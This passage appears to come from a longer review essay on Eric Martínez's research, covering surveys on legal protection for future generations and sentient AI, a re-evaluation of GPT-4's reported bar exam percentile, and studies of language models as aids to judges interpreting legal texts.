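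Existing constitutions suggest that this worry is justified. Martínez and Winter cite research by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler showing that at least a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, usually in relation to the environment. They take this as a sign that lawmakers are coming to accept the principle. But Harris adds that countries do not enforce these protections, even where the wording is strong, which suggests that it is much easier to get countries to agree to protect future generations than to make the sacrifices this requires.

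Martínez and Winter think this gap exists because biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, keep people from acting on a real desire to protect the future. They want lawmakers to design institutions that correct for these biases. They may be right, but the surveys cannot rule out that people care about the far future only a little, because respondents could express concern on the 0–100 questions without giving anything up.

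Martínez and Winter later surveyed 2,938 lay people in ten countries, including Japan, Mexico, South Africa and Spain, for *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*, which Cambridge University Press published online on 17 May 2025. Participants widely supported more legal protection for future people, and legal personhood and standing for at least some of them. In some scenarios about national and international lawmaking, they also put the interests of future people ahead of those of present people. This last result is the most useful because participants had to favour one group over the other. However, the choices were hypothetical, and participants may have favoured present people in other scenarios.

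Surveying ten countries also strengthens the third premise. The earlier evidence came mostly from the English-speaking world, and the academics were mostly liberal, although conservatives in both surveys showed the same general pattern. Harris mentions that academics living in Asia answered some questions differently, so it matters that the new survey included Japan and South Korea. But it did not include China, India or any low-income country, where people might feel differently about giving up growth today to benefit people in the 22nd century.

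### How far ahead people are thinking

Martínez and Winter restated the argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, a working paper dated February 2023. They claimed that support for the principles of legal longtermism does not depend on gender, culture or politics, and that this bears on whether legal longtermism is a valid theory of law. The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press. The bookseller Schweitzer Online gives the book's publication date as 2 September 2025.

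The book's description distinguishes longtermism from familiar appeals to think long-term, such as those about climate change. Those appeals usually look ahead by decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists ask people to consider effects thousands or even millions of years from now. This causes some difficulty for the argument, because the "far future" in the survey of academics began at 100 years. Someone who gave the far future a high score may have been thinking of their great-grandchildren's children and rising seas, and may have had no view about people living 10,000 years from now.

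Support seems to fall as the time span grows. A majority of American professors accepted people born in the next 50 years as legal persons, but only a third accepted people in the very distant future. The share of academics who thought the law could have a predictable influence fell from three quarters at 100 years to two fifths at 1,000. Both results suggest that answers about the next century are a poor guide to how much people care about the year 12,000, though neither measures that.

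The surveys support a modest form of legal longtermism quite well. Many people in several countries say the law should do more for those who will live a century or more from now. They give much less support to the stronger view that the very long run should be among the law's main priorities. Martínez and Winter's claim is defensible because they define legal longtermism broadly enough to include the modest form, but most of the controversy is about the stronger one.

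### What public and expert opinion should count for

Even universal agreement with the stronger view would not show that the law should adopt it. Martínez and Tobia argue for giving expert opinion some weight. They note that in fields such as economics and climate science, people treat expert consensus as a reason to believe something, though not a conclusive one, and they see no reason to treat law differently. They grant that this reason might disappear if politics entirely explained the experts' views.

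The comparison works better for some questions than others. Law professors know more than most people about what existing doctrine permits, so their views on standing deserve some weight. But they have no special training in how much we owe to people who do not exist yet, and nobody has reliable expertise on what a statute will do in 1,000 years. The consensus among climate scientists also rests on measurements that other scientists can check, while a score out of 100 for how much protection a group should get can't be checked that way.

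The usual arguments for considering lay opinion are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars want criminal law to follow ordinary people's views, either because people are then more likely to obey it or because this is more democratic. Tobia instead argues that experimental jurisprudence does more than survey lay people and is an essential part of legal philosophy. His argument concerns research on legal language and concepts, such as what people mean by a rule or by consent. It does not easily apply to the 0–100 questions, which measure what people want the law to do.

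The phrase "democratic mandate" is also too strong. Voters give a mandate when they choose between programmes that involve trade-offs, and can remove the winners if they dislike the result. A few thousand survey answers can't replace that, but they give politicians some reason to think that a law protecting future people would be less unpopular than they might fear.

A reader who commented on the Verfassungsblog post argued that lawmakers can't predict the future well enough to write precise rules about it, and so end up with mission statements. The reader's example was Article 20a of the German constitution, which commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. The example doesn't support the point well, because Germany's Constitutional Court had relied partly on that article in 2021 when it found the country's climate law inadequate. But the people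 who brought that case were already alive, and the court could point to burdens that they themselves would face after 2030.

The other problem was that moral opinions change. Attitudes to homosexuality and drugs have shifted a great deal within a lifetime, and people in 2150 may not want what today's voters would choose for them. This is a good reason to protect things that almost anyone would need, such as a liveable climate or freedom from engineered plagues, and to leave most other choices open. Present opinion still matters, even if it proves nothing about what is right, because a law meant to help people in 2150 has to survive dozens of elections first, and any government elected before then could repeal it.

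## AI as a holder of legal rights and as a test-taker

In 2021, Martínez and Winter asked American adults about nine groups, including two groups of future people and one of sentient AI, meaning AI systems that can feel pleasure and pain. No such system was known to exist, so they asked respondents to assume that one did. Many moral philosophers think that any being with these feelings deserves moral concern. If the law ought to follow morality here, it ought to protect sentient AI too. Martínez and Winter wanted to know whether ordinary people agree.

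### What Americans would grant a sentient AI

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports a survey of 1,061 adults recruited online to resemble the US population. Respondents used the same 0–100 scales as the legal academics to rate how much the law protects each group's welfare and how much it should. Sentient AI averaged 23.78 for current protection, the lowest of the nine groups, and 49.95 for desired protection, where only corporations scored lower (48.05). Respondents thought corporations already had the most protection of any group.

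Martínez and Winter asked about current protection to get a baseline for the answers about desired protection. The resulting figure is a poor measure of the law itself, since legal systems generally gave AI no protection for its own sake and an accurate answer would have been close to zero.

They also asked about legal personhood and standing. A legal person is something the law recognises as holding powers and capacities, such as a company, which can own property. On personhood, respondents judged which groups include at least some "persons", almost the same question law professors had answered. On standing, respondents judged whether each group should be able to sue in at least some possible cases. As in the survey of professors, leaning towards a statement counted as endorsing it.

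Sentient AI received the least support of any group, with 33.39 percent of respondents endorsing personhood for it and 34.87 percent endorsing standing. About 48 percent endorsed each for non-human animals. Some of those who did not endorse either for AI gave answers such as "it depends" rather than no. Some respondents may also have misread the question, since 9 percent did not endorse personhood even for humans in their own country.

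Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, and they endorsed personhood more often. The two groups did not differ significantly on standing, the right to sue. Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion affects people's views on protection and personhood more than their views on standing, but they did not measure compassion.

They also infer that people do not think the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights. Another possible explanation is that respondents found it hard to accept the assumption that AI had this capacity. Someone who pictured an ordinary computer program might give it a low score because they doubted that it felt anything.

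### Whether sentient AI is unusually neglected

Martínez and Winter conclude that people may see sentient AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. Whether this is right depends on how one measures the gap between current and desired protection. Their reported averages give these results:

| Group | Current | Desired | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 40.38 | 84.80 | 44.42 | 2.10 |
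| People living more than 100 years from now | 24.87 | 63.03 | 38.16 | 2.53 |
| People born within the next 100 years | 34.42 | 70.03 | 35.61 | 2.03 |
| Non-human animals | 40.75 | 73.00 | 32.25 | 1.79 |
| Humans in the country | 61.89 | 93.65 | 31.76 | 1.51 |
| Humans elsewhere | 38.57 | 67.75 | 29.18 | 1.76 |
| Sentient AI | 23.78 | 49.95 | 26.17 | 2.10 |
| Unions | 50.16 | 67.74 | 17.58 | 1.35 |
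| Corporations | 79.70 | 48.05 | −31.65 | 0.60 |

Respondents wanted sentient AI to have about 2.1 times the protection they thought it had. This ratio was the same as for the environment and lower only than the ratio for people in the far future. But the difference of 26 points was smaller than for six of the other eight groups. The ratio is high mainly because respondents thought sentient AI had so little protection already.

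The paper's discussion section describes the difference as higher for AI than for virtually any other group, but the averages contradict this. The claim rests on a statistical test of ratios, in which AI had a higher ratio than every group except people in the far future. Martínez and Winter seem to have averaged the respondents' individual ratios. If so, a person who answered 1 and then 50 would count as wanting a fiftyfold increase, and a few such people could change the result a lot. A safer conclusion is that respondents thought a sentient AI would have very little protection and should have a moderate amount, though less than almost any other group.

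### Lawyers, lay people and two policy readings

Law professors were much less willing than lay people to call AI a person. Only about 6 percent of those Martínez and Tobia surveyed thought that "artificially intelligent beings" include some persons. Martínez and Winter think the most likely reason is that lawyers and lay people understand personhood differently, because the two surveys' results also differed for other groups. But the gap was much larger for AI. Lay people were more than five times as likely as professors to endorse personhood for AI, but less than twice as likely to endorse it for corporations or people in the far future. The wording probably explains some of the gap for AI, since the lay survey described an AI that can feel, while "artificially intelligent beings" could mean software that already exists.

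Legal academics and lay people seem to agree on standing for sentient AI. About a third of the academics saw a reasonable basis in existing law for letting it sue, and about a third of lay people thought it should be able to. Martínez and Winter take this as a sign that lay intuitions match what the law allows. The match may be a coincidence, because one question was about what the law is and the other about what it should be. For animals, the environment and future people, the academics' figures were at least nine percentage points higher than the public's.

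Martínez and Winter offer two policy readings for those who think public opinion should guide the law. The first is that legislators should raise the protection of sentient AI well above its present level, since respondents wanted it to double. The second is that they should not do this through personhood or standing, since most respondents did not endorse either. The readings differ on whether to expand AI rights, but a legislature could follow both. Under animal cruelty laws, for example, the state can prosecute someone for torturing a dog, although the dog is not a legal person and cannot sue.

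There is some evidence that people would like such a compromise. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Lima and colleagues asked participants about eleven possible rights for AI. Participants tended to reject most of them, including free speech and the right to make contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment.

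Anthis and his co-authors questioned representative samples of Americans once in 2021 and twice in 2023 for their Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2021, 37 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, close to the third who endorsed personhood or standing in Martínez and Winter's survey. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent supported such rights. Many more, 71 percent, agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect.

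The AIMS survey also asked whether sentient AI should be banned, a question Martínez and Winter left out by asking people to assume that it exists. In 2023, 69 percent of respondents supported a ban. This is consistent with wanting to protect sentient AI, since a person can oppose creating a being that might suffer and still want it treated well if it is created. But a ban and a welfare law are very different projects for a legislature, and the ban had more support than legal rights did. These answers are weak evidence of opinion in late 2026, because they are more than three years old and people's experience of AI has changed a great deal since then.

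### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Martínez's next work on AI was about a real system, GPT-4. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers, and journalists and legal scholars repeated the figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found it surprising for two reasons. First, GPT-4 had supposedly gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but had gained only 40 on the law school admission test. Second, half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had done much worse on other exams that involved writing.

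The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum score of 400, half from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the writing. A score of 270 is enough to pass in most states that use the exam. The exam's publisher does not release percentiles, so calculating one requires choosing a group of candidates for comparison. OpenAI did not explain how it chose its group.

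Martínez found that a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois gives roughly OpenAI's figure. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than first-time takers. Against a chart for July, GPT-4 drops to about the 68th percentile. Even the July group includes many people retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how the model compared with first-time takers and with those who passed:

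| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had no list of first-time takers' scores, so he assumed they follow a normal distribution. First-time takers' published average on the multiple choice is 143.8. The examiners scale the essays to match, so he doubled this to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the spread of scores from New York's pass rate. In the resulting distribution, 62 percent of first-time takers score below GPT-4's 298.

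The same curve shows how GPT-4 compares with those who passed. About 31 percent of first-time takers score below 270 and fail, and 69 percent pass. Another 31 percent pass but score below GPT-4's 298, so GPT-4 did better than about 45 percent of those who passed (31 divided by 69). The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, as does the draft that Martínez (2023) posted in May of that year, but the final paper's tables and results support 45.

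The essay figure for those who passed, the 15th percentile, is less certain. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, on the assumption that they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to balance out.

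The right group to compare GPT-4 with depends on what the percentile is for. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a bar association course that first-time takers seemed the most accurate group, or people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Both are better than a group made up mostly of people who have just failed. But even a fair percentile is a poor measure of legal skill, because lawyers gain little by scoring far above the pass mark and the exam does not test the law of any particular state.

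Martínez also checked the score itself by running GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions 50 times. It got 75.6 percent right on average, almost exactly the original result. The prompt affected the score more than he had first found. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5 percent, slightly better than OpenAI had reported for that half of the exam.

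He had more doubts about the essays. The lawyers who marked them did not report using the official marking guide or having any training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland candidates, whose scores had not been published. Other lawyers later marked some of the essays without knowing who had written them and gave scores at least as high, which is somewhat reassuring. But if GPT-4's true essay score were only nine points lower, it would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

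GPT-4 still passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez agreed that the marking would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. The improvement on GPT-3.5, from about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers to the 62nd, was still very large. He complained that an undocumented and flattering figure could lead lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer to trust the model with work it could not do well.

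GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its bar exam score doesn't show how good current models are. Researchers now also use harder legal tests. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict the outcome of every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures made them look better than they were. Martínez made a similar complaint about GPT-4, but Stillwell and Harrington pointed out the problem in their study themselves.

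### AI models as readers of legal texts

Since moving to Chicago, Martínez has studied whether AI can help judges interpret laws and contracts. Some judges have already tried it. In a 2024 case, a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and the court had to decide whether the work was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models for the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that they could predict how people use words because they had learned from so much everyday writing.

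Martínez tested this idea in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, alongside his study of whether judges use linguistic canons sincerely. He took 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and relied on one interpretive rule over another. He asked 4,533 lay people and 2,373 lawyers how they understood the words. The judge agreed with the majority of lay people in 77 percent of cases and with the majority of lawyers in 79 percent. Martínez concludes that judges usually sincerely try to find the plain meaning, though they sometimes get it wrong.

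The judges did worst with *ejusdem generis*, the rule that a general phrase after a list covers only things similar to those listed. Under this rule, "gin, bourbon, vodka, tequila, rum, and other beverages" would not include orange juice. People read that example this way, but in the real disputes where judges relied on the rule, on average fewer than half of readers agreed with the judges.

Martínez gave the same 180 disputes to seven OpenAI models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority in 78 percent of the cases, and the reasoning model o3 agreed with the lawyers' majority equally often. Both did about as well as the judges. GPT-4 was also better than lawyers at predicting the lay majority's answers, though lawyers were better than any of the models at predicting other lawyers' answers. The newer models had no clear advantage over the older ones on this task.

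The models might have done well because they had seen the court opinions in training, so Martínez asked them to name the case behind each dispute. They usually could not, and they did about as well on those disputes as on the ones where they could. This is some evidence against memorisation, but it is not conclusive, because a model could have learned from an opinion without being able to name the case. The *ejusdem generis* cases are better evidence, because the models often agreed with most readers instead of the judge, which they would not have done if they had simply memorised the rulings.

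He also advises judges to ask a model what percentage of readers would accept an interpretation, because a model asked for a yes or no gives nearly the same answer every time, which hides how much people disagree. He recommends that they also show the model a few disputes for which they already know how readers answered.

Other researchers are much less optimistic. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4, on 138 invented insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether a person was covered, whether the person was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed that the person was covered. These small changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers matched human judgments moderately at best, and only for some wordings.

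The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Martínez mostly counted how often a model matched the majority's answer, which can happen even when the model badly misestimates the size of that majority. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the spread of human answers, which is a harder test. They also mostly used models whose weights anyone can download, while Martínez used leading commercial ones. Still, their result is a serious problem for using models in court, where each side has reason to look for the wording that gives the answer it wants. A judge who follows Martínez's advice would need to try several wordings and report all the answers.

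Kevin Tobia, who surveyed law professors with Martínez, is among the critics. He co-wrote *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle warns against taking the models' word for it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) goes further and calls the practice in its current form "Potemkin interpretation", on the grounds that the models' fluent writing hides how poorly they do the job. Martínez's results count against the claim that models cannot track ordinary meaning at all, but they do not answer the objection that a judge owes the parties reasons, which a percentage from a model does not provide.

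Martínez does not want AI to decide whole cases. He argues that working out how people read a phrase is only one part of judging, and that a tool may be good at this and bad at the rest. In unpublished brain-imaging work, he, Gibson and others found that reading a contract strongly engages the brain's language regions, while judging whether it is valid engages regions for formal and moral reasoning. He also cites evidence that language models were weak at complex reasoning, but they have since improved so much that this part of his argument is out of date.

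Newer evidence supports his caution. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathy for the parties, whereas sympathy influenced professional judges in the same experiment. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Katz and Zamir (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was just, while judges and lay people tried to balance the two. A court that adopted such a model would save time but also change how cases are decided, though some people would prefer a judge who applies the rules strictly.
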